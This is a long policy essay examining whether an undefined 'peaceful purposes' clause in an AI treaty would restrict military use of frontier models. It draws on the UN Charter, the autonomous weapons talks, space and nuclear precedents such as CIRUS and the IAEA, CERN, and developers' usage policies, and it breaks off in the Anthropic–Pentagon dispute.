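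The best argument that an undefined clause would add an obligation is the principle of effectiveness, under which an interpreter should prefer a reading that gives a treaty term some effect. States that only want to repeat the Charter can use the wording of Article 301 of the Law of the Sea Convention, so if they chose different words, they presumably meant something different. Widespread military use can also support this argument, because governments seldom negotiate limits on things that no army wants. Greater military reliance on frontier AI would have given rival states more reason to seek a real restriction.

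This is not decisive, because states often repeat existing obligations in treaties. Article 1 of the North Atlantic Treaty restates the UN Charter's ban on force without adding a wider one. A court would therefore probably read "peaceful" as "non-aggressive" in an undefined AI clause, unless the negotiating record showed that the main military powers had knowingly accepted a wider obligation. Most disputes would never reach a court. Each government would interpret its own promise, and those with the most military AI would have the strongest motive to choose the reading that restricts them least.

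### What the Charter and the laws of war already forbid

Article 301 repeats the ban on the threat or use of force in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter. Article 51 of the Charter preserves the right of self-defence when an armed attack occurs, until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. A state that exercises this right must report to the Council immediately. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice observed that these provisions apply to any use of force, whatever the weapon. They therefore already cover an invasion planned with a frontier model.

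If "peaceful" means non-aggressive, the clause mostly repeats the UN Charter, which already forbids an AI-assisted invasion under Article 2(4) and allows AI-assisted self-defence under Article 51. The word "purposes" might add a small obligation. A secret plan to invade is not yet a use of force, and it is hardly a threat if nobody else knows about it, but using a model to plan the invasion's supplies could already breach the clause. This would rarely matter in practice, because other governments would usually not learn of the plan until the invasion began, when Article 2(4) would already apply.

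The non-aggressive version of the clause would also share Article 2(4)'s limit to states' "international relations", so a government that uses a frontier model to fight rebels on its own territory would violate neither.

The non-military reading would be compatible with a state's right of self-defence. Article 51 provides that nothing in the UN Charter impairs that right, but states can still give up a particular means of defence in another treaty. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, may not use nerve gas even against an invader. States could lawfully give up military uses of frontier AI in the same way, if they were willing to.

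Once fighting starts, the law of armed conflict applies to both the aggressor and the defender. Both must distinguish soldiers from civilians, take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, also requires its parties to check whether a new weapon or method of warfare would be unlawful. A clause that excludes only aggression would leave these rules unchanged. One that also required compliance with the rest of international law, as Gore's 1962 formula did, would repeat them. Neither version would require an army to give up an attack that it could lawfully carry out today.

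### The case for a redundant duty

Supporters of an undefined clause could accept all this and still want the clause, because the treaty's other articles can attach consequences to a duty that states already have.

Dispute settlement is one example. The International Court of Justice can decide a case only if both states have consented. The Charter's ban on force doesn't supply that consent, but many treaties do for disputes about their own terms. In 2003 the Court examined American attacks on Iranian oil platforms because a 1955 commercial treaty between the two countries let it hear disputes about the treaty. It interpreted the treaty in light of the law on force and found that the attacks were not justified as measures necessary to protect American security. Iran still lost its claim because the Court found no breach of the freedom of commerce the treaty protected. An AI treaty with both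 a peaceful-purposes clause and an article on the Court's jurisdiction would let a state that had suffered an AI-assisted attack bring a complaint to the Court about the attack itself.

The clause could also give the parties grounds for suspending cooperation. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, parties may suspend a treaty in whole or in part if one of them violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. If the treaty is multilateral, the other parties must agree unanimously, unless the suspension is invoked by a party specially affected by the breach. If the treaty gave its members chips or access to models, an aggressor could lose them. Without the clause, a state would have a less certain legal basis for withholding promised chips from a country that had attacked another.

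Reporting would clearly be a new duty, because Article 51 requires a state to report only after it has acted in self-defence, while an AI treaty could require annual reports on military uses, including lawful ones.

The reply is right about treaties but weaker about a peaceful-purposes sentence on its own. An article on reporting would create the duty to report, and an article on disputes would give the Court jurisdiction, whatever "peaceful" meant. Of the three benefits, only the grounds for suspension could come from the sentence itself, and they would matter only if the treaty provided cooperation that an aggressor would not want to lose.

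### AI agreements that leave armed forces out

A clause that adds little to the UN Charter might still add something to what states have accepted on AI. The most developed AI agreements mostly don't cover armed forces.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with many members outside the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3 excludes matters of national defence from the convention's scope. It also lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities comply with international law. The defence exclusion copies a limit in the organisation's 1949 statute, so it does not reflect a new judgment about military AI. According to the convention's explanatory report, international law still covers AI used in national defence.

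The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a similar exclusion, with more detail on mixed use. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private company. Recital 24 explains that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. If an army later lends an exempt system to a civilian rescue service, the Act applies to that new use. A system sold for both civilian and military purposes, such as a commercial chatbot that a defence ministry also buys, must comply as well, although the Act does not restrict what the army does with it.

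The UN has also handled civilian and military AI separately. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, and its resolution limited both to the non-military domain. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a yearbook chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, counts the panel among efforts on civilian AI. Military AI has its own meetings, including informal exchanges that the General Assembly agreed to hold in 2026. In October the UN's disarmament research institute was also preparing to launch a forum on military AI. *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (Lederer, 2026) describes it as the first international forum on the subject for the key players.

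None of these texts commits its parties to using AI peacefully, under either reading. A party to the Council of Europe convention that built an AI targeting system would have no duties under the convention for that system. A clause banning military use would therefore add a lot to these agreements, while one banning only aggressive use would mostly repeat the Charter's rule.

### The autonomous weapons talks of 2026

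States have come closest to a binding rule on military AI in their talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention once activated. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose parties decide by consensus. An expert group had a mandate for 2024 to 2026 to draw up "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging the instrument's nature, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair in a United Nations transcript.

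To reach consensus, American and Russian diplomats spent about 15 hours that month privately cutting safeguards from the draft, according to the Post's account in NV. They reportedly removed requirements that systems be "predictable" and "reliable", and a rule that humans verify targets identified by AI before a strike.

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed going straight to negotiations on a new protocol. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes their plan for 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. The convention's review conference rejected this timetable in November. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked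 a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The conference instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to develop an international instrument. States will decide after the drafting whether it is binding.

This is some progress, since the group may now draft an instrument rather than only its elements. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the compromise a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross disagreed and regretted the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC 2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but under the consensus rule a few objectors can block them.

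The talks also show how hard it is to say what existing law already requires. Bruun and colleagues found growing support in 2025 for "context-appropriate human control and judgment" over autonomous weapons. Austria, Pakistan and the Red Cross argued that the law of armed conflict already implicitly requires this. The United States said it was useful guidance but not a legal requirement. A treaty requiring human control would therefore confirm existing law if Austria is right, but add a substantial duty if the United States is right. An undefined peaceful-purposes clause would not resolve the disagreement, because neither reading of "peaceful" depends on human control.

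The proposal with the most support would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict and restrict all others. It is based on the assumption that armies may use AI to fight lawfully. A court interpreting a later peaceful-purposes clause could treat the talks on autonomous weapons as part of the clause's background, which would support reading "peaceful" as "non-aggressive".

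### The reported understanding between Trump and Xi

The United States and China have also discussed military AI directly. In September 2026 the White House announced a regular dialogue with China on "super intelligence", its term for AI, and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. They were far apart on general rules, as Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

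Trump and Xi did reportedly agree about human involvement, according to an interview Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave on 20 November, after returning from the meeting. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the commitment. Under the first, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Under the second, no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first would cover each choice of a target, while one general's order to begin a campaign could satisfy the second, even if software then selected every target. Only the second is easy to reconcile with the American delegation's reported removal of the target-verification rule in Geneva two months earlier.

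Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. International law does not require an agreement to be in writing, so an oral promise between presidents could be binding if they meant it to be. But Bessent's remarks are weak evidence that they did, and it is safer to treat the understanding as a political commitment. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding extends human involvement to conventional operations but doesn't limit their purpose, so an invasion that a human ordered would comply with it.

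### Excluding military AI or calling it peaceful

A government that wants to keep its military AI can ask for an exclusion, as in the Council of Europe convention, or for wording that counts defensive military AI as peaceful. Either would let its army keep using AI, but the two have different legal effects.

Suppose the army uses a frontier model to direct air defences. If the AI treaty excludes such systems, critics can't accuse the government of breaching it, and the government can't cite it in its defence. Whether the system is lawful still depends entirely on other rules. If the treaty instead calls defensive military AI peaceful, the government can cite it to show that all the parties approved this kind of use.

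That approval could bring material benefits. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and its parties undertake to facilitate exchanges of equipment and knowledge. If an AI treaty made a similar promise about chips or models, a state could demand them for its air defences. The treaty's meaning of "peaceful use" could also carry over to other documents, such as supply contracts, if lawyers borrowed it to interpret them.

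Exclusion protects armed forces more in one respect, because it removes all their AI use, even in a war of aggression, from the treaty's reports, inspections and disputes. A treaty that called only defensive use peaceful would leave aggressive use in breach. But governments nearly always describe their own wars as defensive, and without a court to contradict them they could invoke that wording most of the time. Calling defensive military AI peaceful therefore gives military use more legal cover than exclusion does, but less freedom from supervision, and neither would make an unlawful attack lawful.

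If a drafter can't persuade the major powers to accept limits on military AI, leaving the subject out of the treaty would probably do less harm than including an undefined clause. States can add a protocol on an excluded subject later. But states that had already secured a clause under which their military systems count as peaceful would want something in return for giving it up.

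## Learning from peaceful-use promises in shared projects and supplied technology

States have made peaceful-use promises about a space station, a nuclear reactor and several research organisations. These promises cover equipment, material or a joint institution, so they resemble a clause on frontier AI more closely than the rules for Antarctica or the Moon. They also had to work between partners who often wanted different things. In some cases the meaning of "peaceful" loosened once a government had a military use in mind, while in others a tighter limit lasted, at least on paper.

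### Partners judging their own modules

The International Space Station is a joint project of the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of European states. The Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999) reproduces their 1998 agreement. Article 1 of the agreement describes a civil station "for peaceful purposes, in accordance with international law". The definitions in Article 3 don't include "peaceful". Under Article 9, the partner that provides an element of the station, such as a laboratory module, determines whether a proposed use of that element is peaceful.

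Because each partner decides which uses of its own module are peaceful, partners with incompatible readings of the word can share a station. In 1998 Japan read "peaceful" as non-military and the United States read it as non-aggressive, so Japan could keep an American air force experiment out of its own laboratory but couldn't stop it in the American one. Japan also couldn't withhold shared supplies such as electricity, because Article 9 bars partners from using this power to deny one another resources that come from the station's infrastructure.

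Under the same article, a state outside the partnership, or a company from such a state, may use a laboratory only after all the partners have been notified and have reached consensus. The drafters therefore knew how to require a joint decision, and the governments evidently wanted a collective veto over outsiders but not over one another's military work.

A joint AI laboratory could copy the rule, with one state judging how the data centre it supplied may be used and another judging the use of its training data. This would give a cautious state a veto over uses of its own contribution. However, a state that owned most of the compute could do nearly all its military work without asking the others. The modules of a space station also stay separate, whereas training blends every contribution into one set of weights, so no partner could later identify and withdraw its own part.

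### How "non-military" became "non-aggressive" in Japan

When Japan set up its space agency in 1969, its parliament, the Diet, unanimously resolved to use space "for peaceful purposes only". JIIA, a Japanese foreign policy institute, notes that other countries understood the phrase as "non-aggressive" but Japan read it as "non-military". No inspectors checked compliance with the resolution. Ministers explained its meaning when parliament questioned them, and they kept the space programme to science and technology. According to RIPS (2018), a Japanese security research institute, the aim was to catch up with American and European technology, and many politicians valued space for its prestige.

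The limit began to soften long before anyone changed the text. On 6 February 1985 the Japanese government told a Diet committee that "peaceful" still meant non-military, and that the Self-Defense Forces could not possess satellites for lethal or destructive purposes. ISDP's *The Evolution of Japan's Space Strategy* explains that the government also made an exception allowing the forces to use general satellites such as Inmarsat and Intelsat, which carried civilian communications. The Defense Agency still couldn't develop its own satellites.

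This exception became a principle of "generalization", under which a military user's satellite could not perform better than those in general use. Japan launched an intelligence-gathering satellite in 2003 on that basis. *Buying Policy*, an investigation by the Japanese newsroom Tansa, quotes a complaint, in a document from two years before the 2008 law, that the principle may have kept the satellite from reaching its full capability.

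A similar principle for frontier AI would let an army use any model that civilians can buy. The original principle restrained Japan because the best spy satellites were far better than anything on the open market. With frontier AI, the commercial product is often the best available, and the Pentagon's versions of ChatGPT and Grok might well be allowed. The principle would restrict only models that developers had adapted for military work or kept from the public.

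According to ISDP, Japan's Basic Space Law was enacted on 21 May 2008 and took effect on 27 August. Before the bill passed, NTI, an American non-proliferation organisation, reported that draft Article 2 required Japan to follow the Outer Space Treaty and the pacifist spirit of its constitution, while draft Article 14 required the government to promote space activities that would help national and international security. Supporters said this allowed strictly defensive military use and moved Japan from "non-military" to "non-aggressive". Tansa found that the Diet debated the law for only four hours.

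The Space Review attributes the change to North Korea's missile launches in 2006 and China's anti-satellite weapon test in 2007. These probably weren't the only causes, since JIIA lists promoting the space industry among the law's main purposes. The 1985 exception and the 2003 satellite suggest that Japan was already using space for military purposes, and that the law partly formalized this practice. Wilson (2020) describes the opposite view, that Japan had no military space activity before the law, as "conventional wisdom."

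Some Japanese objected that the new standard was too loose. The Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Basic Space Law stirs concern over expanded military use* reports that Sunao Tsuboi, who co-chaired a national organisation of atomic bomb survivors, called the definition of "nonaggression" vague. He worried that any military use would now seem justified if somebody said it was for security.

### The European Space Agency's defence mandate

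Japan needed a new law to change its policy, but the European Space Agency (ESA) has moved into defence without amending its founding Convention of 1975. Article II commits the agency to cooperation in space research and technology "for exclusively peaceful purposes". In *Europe in Space*, Parsonson notes that the preamble stresses the same idea twice more, and contrasts this wording with ESA's new directorate, whose tasks include improving navigation and connectivity in line with member states' security and defence priorities.

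In June 2025 ESA's Council passed a resolution enabling a programme called European Resilience from Space. ESA (2025) described the programme's aims as "resilience and security purposes", starting with frequent, detailed observation of the Earth. Ministers went further in Bremen that November, stating in a resolution that ESA's framework has the tools to develop space systems "for security and defence". ESA put those words on a slide headed "historic change". In its account of the meeting, ESA refers to a mandate for "non-aggressive defence purposes" and explains that the first money will go towards a system for pooling satellite images.

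Breaking Defense's *ESA leaders greenlight $1.6 billion for new 'non-aggressive' space security initiative* (2025) reports that the European Space Agency has for the first time funded an initiative to support the defence programmes of its 23 members. The €1.35 billion, spread over three years, is about 6 per cent of all the funding approved in Bremen. Ministers left subscriptions open into 2026 so that more states could join.

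None of this is necessarily a breach. Pooled satellite images are peaceful if "peaceful" means "non-aggressive", and the members' agreed practice could support that reading. But the same governments that interpreted the phrase were going to pay for the images and, in many cases, hand them to their armed forces. No other party had an interest in holding them to the older meaning. The word "exclusively", which diplomats argued over in the UN's cyber-security talks, didn't prevent the change in meaning.

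### India's peaceful nuclear explosion

Canada supplied India with the CIRUS research reactor under an agreement of 28 April 1956. The archive summary *CIRUS Reactor* (1956) records that India was to use it for peaceful purposes only. The United States supplied heavy water, which the reactor needed to run, for "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes". Neither phrase settled whether a nuclear explosion could be peaceful, and engineers at the time hoped to use nuclear explosions for excavation and mining.

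The checks were very weak. In April 1960 a Canadian diplomat showed an American official Canada's letter to Prime Minister Nehru about fuel for the reactor, and the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960) summarizes the letter's terms. India would keep its own records and audit the fuel once a year. If Canada asked for a joint audit, the two countries would have to write the report together. The audit would cover only plutonium from Canadian fuel, although Canada conceded in the letter that nobody could tell it apart from plutonium made with Indian fuel in the same reactor.

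The American replied that Canada had no safeguards at all. The Canadian explained that the 1956 agreement had contained none, so Canada could hardly insist on them four years later. Canada had lost much of its bargaining power by delivering first. By then India could have finished the reactor alone, and Canada feared for its prestige if the reactor failed.

*The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), a collection from the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, shows that India openly insisted on the freedom to use nuclear technology for "any peaceful purposes", including explosives. In 1970 the United States warned that it would not accept this reading, because a peaceful nuclear explosion was indistinguishable from a weapons test. Prime Minister Trudeau of Canada gave a similar warning. The collection also shows that in February 1972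 State Department analysts predicted that India would call a nuclear device peaceful and therefore consistent with its agreements.

India carried out its nuclear test on 18 May 1974. In *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, written the same day, the American diplomat Schneider (1974) reviewed what Indian officials had said beforehand and found "no dissimulation". They had spoken openly about studying peaceful explosions. The Carnegie Endowment (2006) writes that India "cheated", since the plutonium came from CIRUS and India later admitted that it had tested a weapon design. Both judgments can be right, because India had been open about its reading of "peaceful" but gave a false purpose for this explosion.

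Canada suspended nuclear cooperation that month. Talks on better safeguards then failed, and Canada formally ended the relationship in May 1976, according to a background note by David Martin. The Soviet Union, which had privately discouraged the test, didn't criticise India afterwards and stepped in when Canada stopped supplying fuel and equipment. CIRUS ran until 2010. Canada could withhold future help but couldn't take back the plutonium or the reactor designs, and India based many of its later power stations on those designs. A state that hands over a frontier model's weights would be in much the same position, except that copying weights is far easier than building a reactor.

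### A narrower ban with wider inspection

Canada and India also had a nuclear agreement with proper inspection, covering the Rajasthan power station. *The Text of a Safeguards Agreement Between the Agency, Canada and India* (International Atomic Energy Agency [IAEA], 1974) provides for the IAEA to apply safeguards, which combine accounting with inspection to check whether anyone has diverted nuclear material. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, defines diversion as using nuclear material for a purpose that the relevant agreement prohibits. Inspectors therefore need to know exactly what the agreement prohibits before they can check for diversion.

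The IAEA has worked with two different prohibitions. Its statute, which took effect in 1957, requires it to ensure, as far as it can, that its assistance does not "further any military purpose". The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints the safeguards system that the agency built on this phrase in the 1960s. Under these older agreements, a state promises not to use listed items, such as a supplied reactor, for any military purpose, which rules out submarine engines as well as bombs.

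Even this firm wording had a gap, because a government could call its nuclear explosive peaceful and claim that it served no military purpose. In February 1975, nine months after the Indian test, the agency's director general told its board that the promise also covered nuclear explosive devices of any kind. The IAEA's *Modalities of Application of Agency Safeguards in the Middle East* (1989) records that many later agreements explicitly ban such devices. These bans apply whatever purpose the maker gives, so an inspector no longer has to judge a government's motives.

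States without nuclear weapons that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in 1970, promised not to make nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives but kept the right to other military uses of nuclear material. *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood, 2013) explains that several states wanted to keep the option of nuclear-powered ships. The treaty's prohibition is narrower than a peaceful-use promise, but inspection is much wider because safeguards apply to all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities, not just to listed items.

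A state that wants to fuel a submarine can withdraw material from safeguards under paragraph 14 of the standard agreement in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). It must first tell the agency and confirm that it will not use the material for explosives and that the military use doesn't conflict with any separate promise of peaceful use, such as one it made to the supplier. The state and the agency then agree on when safeguards will stop and resume, and the agency learns the quantity and composition of the material. The agency does not approve the military activity or see classified details of it.

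Paragraph 14 has become controversial now that Australia plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines through AUKUS, its partnership with Britain and the United States. In a 2025 paper on the IAEA's website, China called for governments to discuss the "sensitivity and complexity" of applying the provision. Even a clearly defined exception can cause disputes about procedure, although both sides know which material is at issue.

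The agency's powers are also much stronger than Canada's were over CIRUS. Rockwood lists inspectors' right to enter relevant places at all times, see data and speak to anyone whose job involves the safeguarded items. Inspectors count material and use seals and cameras to detect whether it has been moved between visits. If a state breaks its agreement, the agency can suspend assistance, ask for the return of what it supplied and report the breach to the UN Security Council. These powers apply only if the state has signed a safeguards agreement, since membership of the agency alone doesn't subject it to inspection.

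The older agreements also suggest an answer to Salmeri's question about minerals taken from the Moon. Their safeguards cover each new generation of plutonium produced in a supplied reactor. Some also cover technological information supplied with the equipment, so they can apply to a plant the state builds from supplied designs. An AI clause could similarly cover smaller models that developers train on a frontier model's outputs. But a smaller model might carry no sign of where it came from, whereas plutonium emits detectable radiation.

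### Excluding military work from research institutions

The main restriction on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, refers to military work and does not use the word "peaceful". Article II of its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) says that the organisation "shall have no concern with work for military requirements". The same sentence requires CERN to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. The article then limits CERN to a list of activities, such as building accelerators for research on high-energy particles.

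In a presentation on its governance, CERN (2017) shortened the restriction to "No work for military purposes", but the original wording, "requirements", is arguably easier to apply. It suggests that an armed force has asked for something, so one can look for a contract or a specification, whereas judging "purposes" could involve guessing what a physicist, or the physicist's government, hopes to do later.

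CERN's member states govern it through its Council, and two-thirds of them must approve any major new programme. If the Council can't help settle a dispute about the Convention, the dispute goes to the International Court of Justice unless the states concerned choose another method. The Council can also expel, by a two-thirds majority, a member that fails to meet its obligations. CERN has no inspectors who look for military work, but the duty to publish partly replaces them, because a secret weapons project would break that duty as well as the exclusion of military work.

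CERN's restriction on military work applies only to the laboratory's own work, so armies are free to read what it publishes. This matters little when the results concern the Higgs boson. The requirement to publish helps keep CERN civilian, but it could have the opposite effect at a joint laboratory for frontier AI. That laboratory might have to release its models' weights, and every army could then run them.

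Some German universities have civil clauses, which limit their research to civilian uses. Goessner (2024) traces the idea to the peace movement of the 1980s and the first clause to the University of Bremen in 1986. About 70 universities and colleges now have one. None is in Bavaria, but the state parliament there still banned civil clauses in a law of 23 July 2024. The law also permits Germany and its NATO allies to use research results for military purposes (Bayerisches Gesetz- und Verordnungsblatt, 2024). Another provision obliged universities to work with the German armed forces whenever a ministry found that national security required it.

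A teachers' union and many individuals challenged the law in Bavaria's constitutional court. The GEW's *Verfassungsgericht stoppt Zwang zur Bundeswehr Kooperation an Hochschulen* (2026) puts the number of plaintiffs at about 200. On 3 March 2026 the court struck down the cooperation requirement because only the federal parliament may legislate on defence. The court left the ban on civil clauses in place on procedural grounds, because the plaintiffs hadn't adequately shown a breach of their basic rights, according to the Bayerischer Verfassungsgerichtshof's *Pressemitteilung zur Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026* (2026). Only a university or faculty could have complained about interference with academic self-government, and none had joined the case.

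The two sides disagreed about whose freedom a civil clause affects. The plaintiffs argued that universities should be free to exclude military partners on ethical grounds. According to the Bayerischer Verfassungsgerichtshof's *Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026* (2026), the state government called the law a "ban on a ban" that protects scientists who want to do military research. It added that universities may still focus mainly on civilian research, as long as they don't exclude military work completely. The court accepted that the law favours the individual researcher's freedom.

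Goessner (2025), who opposes the Bavarian law, reports that the Christian Democrats and the Free Democrats want to delete civil clauses across Germany. Even if a university defines its civil clause clearly and applies it sincerely, the government can still abolish it.

### Comparing the wording, the decision-maker and the checks

The table compares the cases on four features. The older and newer nuclear agreements have separate rows because they prohibit different things.

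| Promise | Wording | Who decides | Inspection | Cutting off supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space station | "Peaceful purposes", undefined | The partner that supplied the element | No inspectors for military use | A partner can refuse its own element but not shared resources |
| European Space Agency | "Exclusively peaceful purposes", undefined | Member states | No outside inspectors | States can decline to fund the programme |
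| Japan's 1969 resolution | "Peaceful purposes only", read as non-military | The government, answering to parliament | Parliamentary questions | No outside supplier to enforce it |
| CIRUS reactor | "Peaceful purposes only", undefined | India in practice, over Canadian and American objections | Indian self-inspection, or a joint audit | Canada could stop fuel and help, but not the reactor |
| Older nuclear agreements | No military purpose | The IAEA | International, for listed items | The IAEA can suspend aid and ask for items back |
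| Non-Proliferation Treaty agreements | No nuclear explosives | The IAEA | International, for all material in peaceful activities | As above |
| CERN | No work for military requirements | Member states, then the Court | Publication of results | Members can expel a state |
| Civil clauses | Civilian research only | The university, subject to state law | No outside inspectors | The university can refuse a project |

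Definite wording seems to help, but it doesn't fully explain why some promises constrain governments and others don't. Japan's resolution was no more precise than India's promise, yet it kept the Defense Agency from developing its own satellites for decades. Both governments had publicly committed themselves to a reading of their promise, but India's reading allowed what it wanted to do, while the Japanese government had to defend any exception to its reading in parliament.

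Who judges compliance may matter more. India, Japan and the space station partners all judged their own conduct. The IAEA answers to many governments, some of which will usually want a suspected breach investigated. Collective decisions alone are not a reliable safeguard, because members may want the same change, as the European Space Agency's did. If an AI treaty's members were all military allies, they could loosen its peaceful-purposes clause just as easily.

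The threat to cut off supply worked poorly against India, which had already received what it needed and found another supplier. It might work better against a recipient that depends on continuing deliveries and has no other supplier. A recipient that accesses a model over a network is closer to that position than one that has a copy of the weights.

These few cases can't show which feature caused a clause to hold. They are well known partly because something notable happened, and more obscure agreements might support different conclusions. The features also tend to occur together. The nuclear agreements, for example, combine definite wording, outside inspectors and a sanction, so it is unclear which matters most. Military demand also differed between cases. Armed forces have little use for a particle accelerator, which may explain CERN's civilian character better than Article II does. Japan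 and the European Space Agency both changed course when governments felt less secure, and a better clause might not have prevented that.

### Constraint or respectable cover

Critics of peaceful-purposes clauses suspect that these clauses mostly make military work look respectable. Evidence that a clause delayed or weakened a military capability would show that it constrained a government. The clause would have provided cover if the word "peaceful" helped a government obtain something it would otherwise have been refused.

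Japan provides the clearest evidence of constraint. People who wanted to get rid of the resolution wrote the 2006 document that Tansa quotes, so they had reason to exaggerate the damage, but they were unlikely to have campaigned against a rule that had no effect. The 1985 view also barred the Defense Agency from developing its own satellites, which Japan had the industry to attempt. The resolution probably delayed and weakened Japanese military space programmes, although the country's pacifist constitution and public opinion also held them back.

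The evidence that a peaceful-use promise gave cover to a weapons programme is strongest for India. The promise helped India get a reactor and heavy water that it might not have received for a declared weapons programme, and India then defended a weapons test by calling it peaceful. That description did not persuade Canada. It may have made it easier for the Soviet Union to stay silent, but Moscow also wanted good relations with India and could have stayed silent anyway.

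In the European case, the phrase "non-aggressive defence purposes" allowed the agency to accept a defence mandate while its Convention still read "exclusively peaceful". Without it, members might have had to amend the Convention or put the money into another organisation. The phrase was legally and politically convenient, but it may not give Europe more military satellites, since governments could have bought them through national programmes or the European Union. No one has measured whether it made the public more willing to accept defence work.

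If a peaceful-purposes clause for frontier AI is left undefined and each army interprets it for itself, it seems more likely to provide cover for military use than to limit it. Armed forces already use the models heavily, so there is little chance of delaying military adoption as Japan did with satellites. The safeguards agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty offer an alternative to calling military use peaceful. Under paragraph 14, a state may use nuclear material to fuel a submarine, but it must declare that use as military.

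## Learning from AI companies' limits on military use

Usage policies, which are developers' contractual rules on how their models may be used, come closest to a practical test of limits on military AI. Several developers once wholly or partly excluded armed forces. One of them, Anthropic, has spent most of 2026 fighting the Pentagon in court over two limits it refused to drop.

A contract is weaker than a treaty in several ways. It binds only a company and its customer, so an army that dislikes the terms can buy from someone else. A treaty binds a state whichever model it uses, including one it trained itself. Contracts also operate under national law, which a government customer may be able to change. If the army breaks the terms, the company can sue or stop supplying, but other governments have no right to complain. The failure of a contractual limit therefore doesn't prove that a treaty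 would fail, though it can show which difficulties come from the technology itself.

### How three developers loosened their rules

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies listed "military and warfare" among the forbidden uses. The version published that day dropped those words but kept a rule against using the service to harm people, with "develop or use weapons" as an example. An army could now use the model for paperwork but not, on the face of it, to design weapons.

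Google never banned military use outright. It wrote its AI Principles in June 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven. The principles ruled out weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", along with surveillance that violated international norms. Google said at the time that it would keep working with armed forces in other areas. On 4 February 2025 it removed the list of forbidden applications. The new text refers to human oversight and "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", which is similar to Gore's 1962 formula for outer space.

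Meta kept its ban on military use of Llama, its family of models with published weights, but made exceptions. The acceptable use policy prohibited "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". On 4 November 2024, Meta announced that American national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama, and it later extended this permission to some allies. The policy's wording still suggested the non-military reading of "peaceful purposes", but whether the ban applied now depended on which country's military wanted to use Llama.

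All three changes came within thirteen months, and no court or parliament had to approve them. Japan's government at least had to go before the Diet to defend its exceptions for military satellites.

### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic also partly relaxed its rules for military customers. The fullest account of what followed is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. That July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

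By January 2026 the usage policy for this work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes lethal autonomous warfare as a use in which the model could identify a military target, decide that the conditions for an attack were met and launch the strike.

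These limits don't match either reading of "peaceful". The non-military reading would have ruled out nearly everything the Pentagon wanted from the contract, and the non-aggressive reading doesn't depend on human control. Even the reported use of an Anthropic chatbot to find targets in Iran would probably have complied with both limits, as long as people approved the strikes.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil. It told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the department to include an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services.

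On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that treats a supplier as a danger to national security and excludes it from defence systems. Alternatively, he might treat Anthropic as indispensable and invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

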